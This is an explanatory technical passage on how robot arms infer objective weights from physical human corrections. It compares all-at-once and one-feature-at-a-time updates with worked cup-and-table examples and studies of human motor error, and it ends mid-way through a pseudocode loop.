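# Unintended feature changes in physical corrections of robots, and learning one feature at a time

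## What does a robot learn from a push, and how can it learn the wrong thing?

A physical correction is a push, pull or twist that a person applies to a moving robot to change what it does. For example, if a robot arm is carrying a coffee mug too high on its way to the table, a person may press the arm down. The usual controllers for robots that work near people allow such contact but don't learn from it, so the arm returns to its old path when the person lets go.

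In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) proposed treating the push as information instead. People often intervene on purpose, because the robot is doing something wrong, so the force they apply is evidence about how the task should be done. A robot that uses this evidence can finish the rest of the same task correctly, but it can also draw a wrong conclusion from the push, which is called unintended learning. For example, a hand that presses a mug toward the table may also tip it a little, and a robot that learns from everything the hand did will learn something about tipping mugs that the person never meant to teach. The same four researchers proposed a remedy in *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (2018). *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), a later journal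 paper, gives their fullest account of both the method and the remedy.

### How the arm decides where to move

The robot evaluates a motion by its features, which are measurable properties on a scale from 0 to 1, such as closeness to the table or uprightness of the cup. The research group's code, *beta adaptive pHRI*, has four: distance to the table, orientation of the coffee cup, distance to the person and distance to a laptop. Other systems use many more. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) splits each motion into thirds and records, for each third, the farthest the carried object tipped and the closest it came to the surface below.

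A designer supplies the features in advance, but the robot has to estimate how much each one matters to the person beside it. It stores this estimate as a list of weights, one number per feature, which together form its learned objective. A trajectory is the whole path from start to goal, represented as a series of waypoints. To score one, the robot adds up each feature along the path, multiplies each total by that feature's weight, and sums the results. An optimiser then searches for the path with the highest score, which becomes the planned trajectory.

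The sum also includes the length of the path. In their simulations, Losey and colleagues hold the weight on path length fixed and start the robot with that weight alone, so the arm heads straight for the goal. Doubling every weight at once would not change which path the robot chooses, so a weight means something only in relation to the others. Because the weight on path length is fixed, the weight on closeness to the table determines how long a detour is worth making to keep the cup low.

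The arm then follows its plan using impedance control. At each moment, the motors pull the joints toward their planned positions with a strength proportional to the gap, and damp any difference from the planned speed. *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (Robohub, 2018) compares such an arm to a spring, because it gives way under the hand and moves back afterwards. This keeps contact safe, but the plan stays the same if the weights never change, so a person who wants the mug lower has to hold it down until the task is over.

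A robot that learns from pushes still resists them like a spring. Losey and colleagues recompute the plan from the original starting point rather than from the arm's current position. If the plan always passed through the arm's current position, the person would feel no resistance. That resistance lets the person tell where the robot is heading and whether it needs another push.

### From a push to new weights

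The robot senses the push as torques at its joints, and only for the present instant. To compare whole motions, it must guess the whole path the person has in mind. It does this by bending the planned trajectory in the direction of the push, and the bent path is the inferred trajectory.

*Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O'Malley, 2017) describes a method for bending the path this way on arms that do not learn. The method spreads the displacement from a push smoothly over a stretch of the path ahead and keeps both ends of the stretch fixed. Moving only the waypoint that the person pushed would put a spike in the path. A scaling factor sets how far a given force bends the path, so a light touch moves it a long way when the factor is large, and the person can hardly move it when the factor is close to zero.

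The robot could simply adopt the bent path as its new plan. Losey and colleagues tried this in a simulation where the person wanted coffee kept away from a laptop. Each push changed only the nearby part of the path, so the person had to keep pushing. A robot that used the pushes to learn weights followed the preferred path on its own after four pushes. Weights also apply in places where the person has not pushed the arm. When a person pushes the arm closer to one table, for example, the robot also learns how to pass a second.

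To get from the bent path to the weights, the robot totals the features along both trajectories and subtracts. The feature difference is the totals of the inferred trajectory minus those of the planned one. Under all-at-once learning, every weight then moves in proportion to its entry in that difference:

**new weights = old weights + learning rate × feature difference**

or, in symbols, θ′ = θ + α ΔΦ. The robot replans with the new weights, carries on moving, and repeats the cycle if the person pushes again.

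Bajcsy and colleagues derive this rule by simplifying a much larger decision problem. The robot assumes that the person's inferred trajectory is better than the one it planned. Its current weights don't score the inferred trajectory higher, or the robot would have planned it, so the weights must be wrong. The robot therefore looks for weights under which the inferred trajectory outscores the planned one by as much as possible. Larger weights would always widen this margin, so the robot subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from its starting weights. Maximizing the margin minus the penalty gives the all-at-once rule, in which a higher learning rate corresponds to a milder penalty. The rule raises a feature's weight if the feature is higher on the inferred trajectory than on the planned one, lowers it if the feature is lower, and leaves it unchanged if the feature is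 the same.

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, describe this assumption as common in work on corrections. They stress that the corrected motion only has to be more acceptable than the one it replaces, and may not be the motion the person would most like to see. The person therefore doesn't have to demonstrate a perfect path with a heavy, many-jointed arm.

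This kind of learning works on a real robot arm. Bajcsy and colleagues had ten people correct a seven-jointed arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or took it over a laptop, and compared an arm that learned from the pushes with one that yielded without learning. With the learning arm, people used less force and spent less time pushing, and the arm came closer to the motion it should have made (p < 0.0001 for each). On a seven-point scale for understanding what they wanted, people rated the learning arm 5.1 and the other 1.7, though they found the learning arm no easier to predict. However, each task had only one weight to learn, so a clumsy push could not change a second weight by mistake.

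### A cup that comes down tilted

The arm now has two weights to learn, written in the order (closeness to table, uprightness). They start at (0, 0.5), so the arm favors paths that keep the cup level and ignores height. The person's true weights are (0.5, 0.5), and the learning rate is 1. To keep the arithmetic short, the feature totals also run from 0 to 1, and the paths are so close in length that length only breaks ties.

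The arm plans a high, level path with totals of (0.2, 1.0). The person presses down. The cup sinks, but the wrist of the robot turns a little under the hand, and the inferred trajectory has totals of (0.6, 0.8). The feature difference is (+0.4, −0.2), and the rule gives

(0, 0.5) + 1 × (+0.4, −0.2) = (0.4, 0.3).

The push was meant to raise the weight on closeness to the table, and it did, from 0 to 0.4, most of the way to its true value. But it also lowered the weight on uprightness from 0.5, which was already correct, to 0.3, so the robot now puts less priority on avoiding spills.

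The assumption behind the rule still holds, because the person's true weights give the planned trajectory a score of 0.60 and the inferred one 0.70. The inferred trajectory is better overall but worse in one respect. The rule treats the −0.2 as a preference for a less upright cup, when it was only a side effect of getting the cup down. The update still improves the estimate as a whole, reducing the distance between the robot's weights and the true ones from 0.5 to about 0.22, but it does harm through what the planner does next.

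Suppose the arm has two more possible paths, a fairly low one that keeps the cup level and an even lower one that it reaches by tipping its wrist. Such trade-offs are common for jointed arms in tight spaces. Jain and colleagues show a scene where an arm can move a cup past some objects either by contorting itself or by tilting the cup.

| Path | Totals (table, upright) | Score before the push, weights (0, 0.5) | Score after the push, weights (0.4, 0.3) | Score by the true weights (0.5, 0.5) |
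|---|---|---|---|---|
| High and level (first plan) | (0.2, 1.0) | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Inferred from the push | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Low and level | (0.5, 1.0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Lowest, cup tilted | (0.9, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.70 |

Before the push, the high path and the low, level path score the same, and the robot takes the high one because it is slightly shorter. After the push, the robot takes the tilted path, which wins by 0.51 to 0.50. The person would have preferred the low, level path. A trajectory's regret is how much lower it scores than the best one under the person's true weights, and the tilted path's regret is 0.05.

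The robot tips the cup because the push accidentally lowered the weight on uprightness. If that weight had stayed at 0.5, with the same 0.4 on closeness to the table, the low, level path would have won by 0.70 to 0.61. The replanned motion tips the cup further than the push did, lowering its uprightness to 0.5 rather than 0.8, because the planner chooses whichever motion scores highest under the new weights.

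So the person has to correct the robot again to repair something that was fine before the push. A clean twist, which raises uprightness by 0.2 and changes nothing else, brings the weights to (0.4, 0.5), where one clean push would have put them at the start. But the twist may also lift the arm a little. If the feature difference is (−0.1, +0.2), the weights become (0.3, 0.5). The cup is level again, but the robot has lost part of what it learned about the table, and the person needs a third correction to restore it.

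Losey and colleagues saw the same thing with a simulated person who wanted the cup lower but tended to pull it toward their body while correcting it. Under all-at-once learning, the robot at first treated distance from the person as important. The simulated person then struggled to undo the mistake in the second half of the movement.

There is a theoretical reason to expect such errors to fade over many corrections, but it does not cover persistent bias. Jain and colleagues use the same update for paths that a user has improved by hand, and they prove an upper bound on the average regret over many rounds of feedback. The first part of the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, provided that each improved path closes, on average, at least some fixed fraction of the gap between the robot's path and the best one. The push on the cup easily meets this condition, gaining 0.10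 out of a possible 0.15. The second part comes from rounds in which biased feedback fails the condition, and it does not shrink while the bias lasts. If the push had reduced uprightness by more than 0.4, the inferred trajectory would have been worse than the plan by the person's own standards, and the second part would remain for as long as the person kept pushing that way.

Even with good feedback, the guarantee is for an average over many rounds. The motions in the ten-person study lasted fifteen seconds, which leaves time for only a handful of corrections. An error that would cancel out over a hundred pushes can still make a robot carrying a full cup of coffee spill it on the table.

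The same problem arises with other tasks and other numbers. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) describes a person dragging a robot arm away from a laptop. The drag also moves the arm away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. Any of these changes could explain the drag, so a robot can fit the correction perfectly and still learn the wrong one. More careful users would only partly solve this, because human input to many-jointed arms is usually noisy (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*). The 2018 remedy, one-at-a-time learning, restricts the update by letting the robot change only the weight of the feature the person most likely meant to change with each correction. In the cup example, this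 would have left the weight on uprightness at 0.5 if the robot had guessed correctly.

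## Why do people change features they did not mean to change?

In the cup example, the person pressed down and the robot's wrist turned. A side effect like this can happen because geometry links the two features, the arm turns as it gives way, the person's hand slips or drifts, or the robot misinterprets an accurate push. The cause matters because practice can make a person's hand steadier but won't help when geometry links the features.

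### Features that move together

Any push off a straight line to the goal makes the path longer. Suppose the line is one meter long and a person pushes its middle 10 centimeters to one side. If the new path is two straight legs, it is 102 centimeters long. A push of 20 centimeters makes it 108. Doubling the push roughly quadruples the extra length, so path length changes noticeably only when the correction is large. A robot that also learns its weight on path length would conclude from the detour that the person prefers longer paths, while a robot that keeps this weight fixed would not.

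Dragging an arm away from a laptop also changes several features at once. Ngui and colleagues tested how badly such links can distort what a robot learns. They placed a cup beside a laptop and wanted the robot to avoid only the laptop, so they trained four models on example motions that led the arm away from it. All four models learned to avoid the area where both objects stood, rather than the laptop itself. The researchers had generated the motions themselves, so a novice's clumsiness cannot explain the result. Moving the arm away from one object also moved it away from the other, so nothing in the motions distinguished the two.

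### An arm that turns as it gives way

Height and tilt are less tightly linked. An arm with enough joints can lower a cup without tipping it, but the person has to guide the joints to do that. A cup can move in three directions and rotate about three axes, so a seven-joint arm has one more joint than it needs, and its elbow can swing while the cup stays still. Someone holding the arm at one point has to control all of this with a single grip.

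A simplified arm shows why pressing down tends to tilt the cup. The arm reaches out horizontally, and its shoulder, elbow and wrist bend up and down like hinges. These joints are 70, 40 and 10 centimeters behind the hand, and each gives way like a spring of the same stiffness. When a person presses the hand down with 10 newtons, about the weight of a liter of water, the torque at each joint is the force times the joint's distance from the hand, which gives 7, 4 and 1 newton-meters. All three joints bend the same way, so the cup tilts by the sum of their rotations.

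To keep the cup level, the person has to twist the hand back with 4 newton-meters while pressing. That leaves joint torques of 3, 0 and −3, so the rotations cancel. But the cup now sinks only about a quarter as far, so the person would have to push and twist almost four times as hard to lower it the original distance without tilting it. Real arms have more joints and unequal springs, but a force at one point still usually turns the hand as well as moving it.

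Emmerich (2015), in *Efficient and Intuitive Teaching of Redundant Robots in Task and Configuration Space*, measured how well people manage all the joints of a real arm. Workers at a German factory, most of whom had no experience with robots, guided the tip of a seven-joint arm along a foam track while trying to keep the arm clear of foam obstacles. One group of 24 had to manage every joint. For another 24, a controller steered the rest of the arm around the obstacles, so they only had to guide the tip.

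| | Managed every joint | Guided only the tip |
|---|---|---|
| Largest distance from the track, average per person | 12.2 cm | 4.9 cm |
| People who hit an obstacle | 22 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| Average time | 93 s | 45 s |

Emmerich traces the worst errors to the elbow. Some workers began with the elbow on a side that suited the start of the track but not the later part, so they had to swing it across midway, and the tip left the track as they did. The number of joints doesn't fully explain the gap between the groups, because the controller also had a stored solution for avoiding the obstacles.

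Locking one of a robot arm's joints makes it harder to demonstrate a task. In *Investigating the Impact of Robot Degree of Redundancy on Learning from Demonstration*, Bilal, Chacon and colleagues had 24 novices lead a seven-joint arm through two tasks, once with every joint free and once with a wrist joint locked. In one task, the arm pressed two buttons with its tool square to each. In the other, it lifted an upright block and put it into a hole. Locking the joint added about 26 seconds to each demonstration of the button task and 33 seconds to each of the block task. Failed attempts at the button task rose from 20 to 98, but failures at the block task did not change significantly. Both tasks required a particular orientation, and people handled the joints nearer the base more often when the wrist joint was locked.

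The two results are compatible because Emmerich's controller moved the spare joints for the person, whereas a locked joint leaves the person fewer ways to reach the same pose. Tuma, Monetti and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Scalable Kinesthetic Teaching via Observer-based Hand-guiding with Active Support*, also leave all the joints free but damp the spare motion, so a person guiding the tool does not have to control the rest of the robot.

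People also make better corrections when they can pause to check them, which they can't do while pushing a moving arm. In a 2012 study that Losey and colleagues cite, Akgun and colleagues let people correct a robot's waypoints by hand while the robot was not performing the task. Keyframes are separate stored poses, so a person can set the position, check the orientation and fix it before moving on. Emmerich notes that keyframes took longer to record than a continuous motion in earlier comparisons, and that they leave out timing.

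Other ways of steering a robot arm have side effects too. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), users found a joystick awkward for precise orientation, and their hand gestures sometimes moved the arm vertically unintentionally. They described guiding the arm by hand as intuitive and able to express every motion, so it may still be the best of the three methods for adjusting a cup's tilt, even though it is hard.

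### What the person's hand adds

People make errors even when moving only their own hand. Some of these errors are random, and others are systematic biases that vary with where the person is reaching. *Motor biases reflect a misalignment between visual and proprioceptive reference frames* draws on thirty years of reaching experiments and traces the biases mainly to a mismatch between two maps of space, one centered on the eyes and one on the body.

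Losey and colleagues simulated a person who made both kinds of error by drawing each push from a normal distribution around the best push, then shifting the distribution toward the person's body. The shift is a modeling assumption. The reaching experiments suggest that real biases are less uniform, so a robot could not remove them by subtracting the same amount everywhere.

People also push when they are trying not to. Edraki, Serré and colleagues (2026), in *Force-velocity coupling limits human adaptation in physical human–robot interaction*, ran two experiments with 59 students in total. Each student held the handle of a robot that traced an ellipse, and tried to follow without dragging or pushing. A freely moving hand slows down in bends, with its speed proportional to the cube root of the curve's radius. The ellipse was three times as long as it was wide, so a hand following this pattern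 moves three times as fast along the flat sides as around the tight ends. In some trials the robot moved this way. In others it kept a constant speed, or exaggerated the pattern by moving nine times as fast along the flat sides as around the ends.

The students pressed harder on the handle in both of the unnatural conditions. Reversing the direction of travel made little difference, which suggests that the forces come from how people control movement more than from the mechanics of their arms. A robot that learns from force could mistake this pressure for a correction. But the robot in the experiments was very stiff and never changed course, so the forces may be larger or smaller on a more yielding arm.

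People are also too slow to prevent some unintended changes. Tuma and colleagues design their controller around earlier evidence that people control their movements at no more than about two cycles per second. If the robot's wrist turns and settles within half a second of a push, the person has little chance to cancel the turn. Tuma and colleagues also note that guided motions become less accurate and less consistent as people tire over long sessions.

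People notice some side effects and accept them. Losey and colleagues model a person who weighs the task against their own effort, with a penalty that grows with the square of the force. In the cup example, the push lowers uprightness by 0.2, a loss of 0.10 under the person's true weights. If the effort penalty for twisting the cup level would be more than 0.10, it makes sense to leave the cup tilted. The robot then learns from a tilt that the person didn't want but didn't think worth fixing.

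Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, tested whether people trade precision against effort. Sixty people each watched a robot arm place 64 shapes into colored holes, and guided it by hand whenever they thought it needed correcting. They were split into six groups of ten. Each group saw the arm head for the right hole in either 25 or 75 percent of trials, and saw it move in one of three ways. It moved directly, exaggerated its motion to reveal its goal early, or hid its goal by first moving toward other holes. The participants believed the robot was learning from them, but it followed preset paths.

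The researchers measured effort by the torque a person applied over the whole of the first correction in a trial. They measured precision by how close the gripper was to the correct position and rotation when that correction ended. More effort was weakly associated with more precision in every group. The six rank correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.18, where 1 is a perfect match. Only two, both for the robot that usually failed, are clearly above zero for samples of this size.

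Wang and colleagues take this as support for the trade-off, but it is weak support. People may have pushed harder partly because the robot was further off course, which could hide a stronger relationship. In any case, a robot should not treat a forceful correction as a careful one. The precision score also adds position and rotation together, so it cannot show whether people gave up accuracy in rotation to get the position right.

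The same study found that people correct robots unnecessarily. When the robot was usually right, they corrected about 10 percent of the motions that would have succeeded anyway, compared with 2 percent when it was usually wrong. They also missed fewer of the better robot's real failures, 3 percent compared with 11 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and intervene at the first sign of trouble. A robot that learned from these unnecessary corrections would change weights that were already good enough for the task.

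### What the robot adds

Even a perfect push can have side effects, because the robot works out most of the inferred trajectory by itself. Losey and colleagues compute it as

ξ_h = ξ_r + μ A⁻¹ U_h

Here ξ_r is the planned trajectory and ξ_h the inferred one. U_h is the push, which is zero at every moment except the present, and μ is the scaling factor. The matrix A links each waypoint to its neighbors. In the version used in the experiments, the shift is largest where the person pushed and decreases linearly to zero at the start and the goal.

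Suppose a path has ten equal steps, and a push lowers the third waypoint by 10 centimeters. The fifth waypoint then drops by about 7 centimeters and the seventh by about 4. In total, the waypoints drop by 50 centimeters, 40 of them at waypoints the person never touched. If the seventh waypoint passes a laptop, the push has also changed the robot's distance from the laptop.

The formula changes each joint's path in proportion to the torque on that joint. In the simplified arm above, a straight press puts torque on all three joints, so the inferred trajectory tilts the cup along most of the path, even if the person pressed for only a moment.

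Preferences about speed and timing are especially hard to infer from a bent path. Bending the path moves its waypoints but doesn't change their times. If a sideways push makes the path longer, the arm has to cover the extra distance in the same time, so the push looks like a request to go faster.

A person who wants the arm to slow down might pull back against its motion. Suppose the arm is moving in a straight line in ten steps of 10 centimeters each, and the person pulls the third waypoint back by 6 centimeters. The first three steps shrink to 8 centimeters each, and the other seven stretch to almost 11. The inferred trajectory is now slower over the part the arm has already covered and faster over the part still to come, which is the opposite of what the person wanted. A feature that measures average speed would not change, because the average speed is the same. Nor would the feature that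 Losey and colleagues call "velocity", because it measures path length.

The pull may not have been deliberate. Edraki and colleagues found that the students' unintended forces acted along the direction of travel as well as across it. A backward force can therefore mean that the person wants the arm to slow down, or only that their hand isn't keeping up with it.

### Random errors and consistent ones

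Repeated corrections average out random errors but not consistent ones. Suppose every push that lowers the cup also reduces its uprightness by 0.02, with a random error that is typically 0.08 in either direction. With a learning rate of 1, all-at-once learning adds these changes together. After 16 pushes, the consistent errors total 0.32, and the random errors, which partly cancel, typically total 0.32 as well. After 64 pushes, the consistent total is twice the random one. The intended change also grows with every push, so the random error shrinks relative to it, while the consistent error does not. This assumes that the person keeps pushing in the same way and never corrects the tilt.

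Much of the unintended change is consistent, because the same press on the same arm turns the same joints and the robot changes its path by the same formula each time. The main exception is random variation in the person's hand movements, which can still outweigh the consistent part when there are only a few corrections.

People can learn to cancel a consistent error, but it takes practice. In *Interaction between decision-making and motor learning when selecting reach targets*, people moved a cursor that strayed from their true direction by a fixed angle, plus random noise that was stronger in some directions than in others. They tended to choose targets in the less noisy directions, but less so as the fixed angle grew. After training with a 40-degree angle, they took more account of the noise again. A large consistent error that people have not yet learned to cancel can therefore also make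 them worse at avoiding random error.

In the second ellipse experiment, Edraki and colleagues had students practice for about an hour on each of three days. When the robot moved at unnatural speeds, the unwanted forces fell only among students who saw a cursor that turned red when they pressed too hard. A person correcting a robot as it carries a cup to the table has only a few seconds to practice and gets no such signal.

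## How does the robot pick the one feature the person meant?

The robot picks whichever feature the push changed most and updates only that feature's weight. In the cup example, where the feature difference was (+0.4, −0.2), the robot picks closeness to the table. The weights become (0.4, 0.5) instead of the (0.4, 0.3) of all-at-once learning, and the cup stays level.

Losey and colleagues derived this rule by simplifying a more careful one, in which the robot compares each push with the correction a perfect user would have made. The two rules sometimes select different features. Scaling the features differently can also change which feature either rule selects.

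### What a perfect correction looks like

The derivation assumes that a person means to change only one feature at a time. Even a perfect push can change other features, though. For example, a person who wants the cup lower is pushing toward the path that is best when height matters more, and that path may tilt the cup a little to lower it.

To find out what a perfect push would change, Losey and colleagues consider how the best path would respond if a single weight changed:

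J_i = ∂Φ(ξ_r) / ∂θ_i

Here Φ(ξ_r) is the list of feature totals along the planned trajectory, and θ_i is the weight on feature i. J_i lists the rate at which each feature's total changes as θ_i rises and the robot replans.

Suppose that for some arm J_table = (1, −0.6) and J_cup = (−0.6, 0.6), again in the order (closeness to table, uprightness). If the weight on closeness to the table rose by 0.1, the best path would gain about 0.1 in closeness and lose about 0.06 in uprightness. If the weight on uprightness rose by 0.1, the best path would gain 0.06 in uprightness and lose 0.06 in closeness.

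Increasing the weight on a feature never produces a path with less of it, as long as the optimiser finds the best path. The old path scores at least as high as the new one under the old weights, and the new path scores at least as high as the old one under the new weights. Only that feature's weight has increased and the others are unchanged, so the new path must have at least as much of the feature.

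J_i is informative only where the best path changes smoothly with the weights. It would not work for the four fixed paths in the cup example, because a small change in a weight either leaves the robot on the same path or switches it to another. A real arm can adjust its path by any amount, but its best path can still jump, for instance from passing an obstacle on the left to passing it on the right.

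### Scoring each feature against the push

Because people push imperfectly, the feature difference ΔΦ rarely lines up exactly with any J_i. Losey and colleagues assume that it tends to point along the J_i of the feature the person has in mind, and model the chance of seeing a given difference as

P(ΔΦ | i) ∝ exp(|J_i · ΔΦ|)

The dot product J_i · ΔΦ multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. It is large when the push changed the features in the proportions that a perfect correction of feature i would have. The exponential grows with the size of the dot product, so the most likely target is the feature for which that size is largest:

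i* = the i that maximizes |J_i · ΔΦ|

For the push of (+0.4, −0.2), the table scores 0.4 + 0.12 = 0.52. The cup's dot product is −0.24 − 0.12 = −0.36, so it scores 0.36, and the robot picks the table.

The robot compares absolute values because a person may want less of a feature as well as more. Suppose the robot carries the cup too low and the person lifts it, which also levels it slightly, for a feature difference of (−0.4, +0.1). The dot products are −0.46 for the table and +0.30 for the cup. The robot picks the table because 0.46 is larger than 0.30. If it compared the signed values, it would pick the cup. The direction of the push still matters in the next step, where the robot lowers the weight on closeness to the table because that feature fell.

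Once it has picked a feature, the robot sets every other entry of the feature difference to zero and applies the usual update to what remains:

ΔΦ_h = (0, …, ΔΦ_i*, …, 0)

θ′ = θ + α ΔΦ_h

Losey and colleagues call ΔΦ_h the intended feature difference. In the cup example it is (+0.4, 0).

The robot treats its pick as certain, even when that feature is only slightly more probable than the other. If both features are equally likely beforehand, scores of 0.52 and 0.36 give the table a probability of only 54 percent. That figure shouldn't be taken too literally, because multiplying every J_i by ten would raise it to 83 percent. The pick would stay the same, since the method uses only the ranking of the scores.

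The robot picks one feature at each timestep, so it can learn about several features over the course of a task. Suppose the weights for the table and the cup both start at 0, and the arm carries the cup too high and tilted. The person presses down, for a feature difference of (+0.4, −0.1), and then twists the cup upright, for a difference of (−0.1, +0.3). The robot updates only the table weight during the press and only the cup weight during the twist, which brings the weights to (0.4, 0.3). All-at-once learning would have reached (0.3, 0.2), because each movement would have reversed part of the other's update. The person doesn't need to announce the switch from height to tilt, because the robot picks again at every timestep.

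### The shortcut

A robot could estimate J_i by raising weight i slightly, replanning, and comparing the new feature totals with the old ones. With four features, it would need four extra plans each time the weights change, which happens while the person is still pushing. Losey and colleagues need a response within milliseconds to seconds, so instead of computing J_i, they use a list with a 1 in position i and zeros everywhere else, assuming that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature.

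The dot product then reduces to a single entry of the feature difference, and each feature's score is how much it changed. This gives the rule "update the feature that changed most". In the research group's code, *beta adaptive pHRI*, the setting "max" selects this rule and "all" selects all-at-once learning.

In the full derivation, Losey and colleagues first make the intended feature difference proportional to J_i*, which for the table would be (1, −0.6). Using that in the update would lower the weight on uprightness, even though the robot had just decided that the person meant only the table. The shortcut also avoids this problem, because its feature difference has a single non-zero entry and so changes only one weight. A robot with enough computing power to calculate J_i could use it to pick the feature and still update only that feature's weight.

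Computing J_i may become practical, as Losey and colleagues expect that better hardware could make some of their approximations unnecessary. A robot could also compute J_i before the person touches the arm, because J_i depends only on the weights and the plan. During a long push, however, the weights keep changing, so the robot would have to either recompute J_i or use an outdated value.

### When the shortcut picks a different feature

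Suppose a second person cares more about height, with true weights of (0.8, 0.5). The robot's estimate has reached (0.6, 0.5), so only the weight on closeness to the table is still too low. With the same J_table as before, a perfect correction would raise that weight by 0.2 and change the features by (+0.2, −0.12). The person gets the height right but lets the wrist turn further than necessary, so the feature difference is (+0.2, −0.3).

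The full rule scores the table at 0.2 + 0.18 = 0.38 and the cup at 0.12 + 0.18 = 0.30. It picks the table because a lower path would also tilt the cup somewhat, so the tilt is partly evidence about height. If the robot then updates only the table weight, its weights become (0.8, 0.5), which is exactly right.

The shortcut ignores the link between the features. It compares 0.2 with 0.3, picks the cup, and moves the weights to (0.6, 0.2). The robot has learned nothing about height, and its weight for the cup, which was correct, is now wrong.

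The full rule's answer is fragile too. J_table is longer than J_cup (about 1.17 compared with 0.85), and a longer list produces higher scores for most pushes. A robot can remove this advantage by scaling each J_i to a length of 1, so that only its direction matters. This is reasonable because a high score is weak evidence that the person meant a feature if that feature scores highly for almost any push. After this scaling, the table scores 0.33 and the cup 0.35, so the full rule also picks the cup.

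Changing the scale of a feature can have the same effect. Suppose the designer stretches the uprightness scale by 29 percent, so that each total responds equally strongly to its own weight. The feature difference becomes (+0.2, −0.39), J_table becomes (1, −0.77), and J_cup becomes (−0.77, 1). The person, the arm and the push are unchanged, but the full rule now picks the cup.

| Rule | Score for table | Score for cup | Pick |
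|---|---|---|---|
| Full rule | 0.38 | 0.30 | Table |
| Shortcut | 0.20 | 0.30 | Cup |
| Full rule, each J_i scaled to length 1 | 0.33 | 0.35 | Cup |
| Full rule, uprightness scale stretched by 29% | 0.50 | 0.54 | Cup |

All the versions that pick the cup's angle calculate correctly. A push of (+0.2, −0.3) is close to what someone would do if they wanted the cup lower, and even closer to what they would do if they wanted it less upright. A robot could decide using the fact that people rarely want a tilted cup, but the method treats every feature as equally likely in advance.

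With only two features, the shortcut matches the full rule whenever both feature totals are equally sensitive to their own weights. Call that sensitivity a, and call the effect of each weight on the other feature's total c. That effect is the same in both directions because both are the same second derivative of the best achievable score. If the push changes the features by x and y, the squares of the two full scores differ by (a² − c²)(x² − y²). Since c can't be larger than a in size, the feature that changed more never gets the lower score. Losey and colleagues say they normalize all their features to have the same sensitivity. If they mean this kind of sensitivity, the shortcut chooses as well as the full rule when the robot has just two weights to learn.

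With three features, the shortcut and the full rule can pick different ones. Suppose a robot has weights for distance from a laptop, distance from the table's edge and uprightness. The laptop stands near the edge, so moving away from one usually means moving away from the other. Each feature's total responds to its own weight at a rate of 1. Each distance's total also responds to the other distance's weight at a rate of 0.9, while uprightness is independent of both. A person drags the arm away from the laptop and tips the cup, changing the three features by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. The shortcut picks uprightness, which changed the most. The full rule adds 0.9 times the change in each distance to the other's score, so the laptop scores 0.86, the edge 0.85 and uprightness 0.60. It picks the laptop, but by only 0.01 over the edge.

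### How scaling decides the pick

Putting every feature on a scale from 0 to 1 does not make the features comparable. Suppose a push lowers the cup by 10 centimeters along the whole path and tilts it by 15 degrees. If closeness to the table runs from 0 to 1 over a height of one meter, it changes by 0.10. If uprightness falls evenly from 1 for a level cup to 0 for a cup on its side, it changes by 0.17, so the robot picks uprightness. If the designer had spread the closeness scale over half a meter, closeness would have changed by 0.20 and the robot would have picked closeness instead.

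The shape of a scale matters as well as its range. A designer might measure uprightness by the cosine of the tilt angle, which also runs from 1 for a level cup to 0 for a cup on its side. The cosine barely changes at small angles, so a tilt of 15 degrees would lower uprightness by only 0.03. The robot would then pick the table on either height scale. This would help if people often tilt the cup slightly by accident, but it would make the robot slow to detect when someone is deliberately fixing a small tilt.

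The robot compares each feature's total change over the whole path, so it is less likely to pick a feature that applies to only part of it. In the ten-step path from earlier, a push at the third waypoint spreads along the whole path. A person moves that waypoint 10 centimeters sideways to avoid a laptop and accidentally lowers it by 4 centimeters. Added over all the waypoints, the path moves 50 centimeters sideways and 20 centimeters down. If the laptop feature only measures distance at the third and fourth waypoints, it includes about 19 of the sideways centimeters, while the height feature includes all 20 of the downward ones. If both features have the same scale per centimeter, the robot picks height, even though the person mainly pushed sideways.

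Scaling also affects how fast the robot learns. If a designer doubles the scale of a feature, each push changes its total twice as much, so its weight moves twice as far. The weight also needs to be only half as large to express the same preference. A single push therefore shifts the preference four times as much. Under both all-at-once and one-at-a-time learning, bad scaling can make the robot learn a feature's weight too fast or too slowly. Under one-at-a-time learning, it can also stop the robot from learning the weights of other features.

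Other methods of learning from human behavior have a similar weakness. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) examines Abbeel and Ng's method, which imitates an expert by matching the expert's feature totals. The method guarantees a score close to the expert's only if its feature scaling agrees with the true one. The paper gives a formula for a case with two features. If the totals match to within 0.05 and the expert's total on the second feature is 0.5, the imitator's score is 90 percent of the expert's when the two features truly have equal scales, but zero when the first feature's true scale is ten times the second's.

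A robot can avoid this problem by comparing forces rather than feature totals. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that searches for the smallest push that would have produced the same change in its features. If the person pushed much harder than that, the features explain the push poorly. The robot in the paper uses this comparison to decide how far to trust a correction, but a robot could also make the comparison for one feature at a time and pick the feature that leaves the least force unexplained.

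Suppose a downward force changes only the cup's height and a sideways force changes only its distance from the laptop. A person pushes with 8 newtons down and 6 newtons sideways, which makes 10 newtons in total. Making the same change in height alone would take 8 newtons, and making the same change in distance alone would take 6. Height therefore explains the push better, whether the designer measures it in centimeters or meters. However, the robot would need to run a separate search for each feature, which brings back some of the computation that the shortcut avoids.

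### The complete loop

The steps of the full method below follow the algorithm that Losey and colleagues published, except for the minimum change m, which is added here.

```
choose the features and their scales
choose starting weights θ, learning rate α, minimum change m
ξ_r = best trajectory from start to goal under θ

at each timestep until the task ends:
    pull the joints toward ξ_r with impedance control
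    if the person is pushing:
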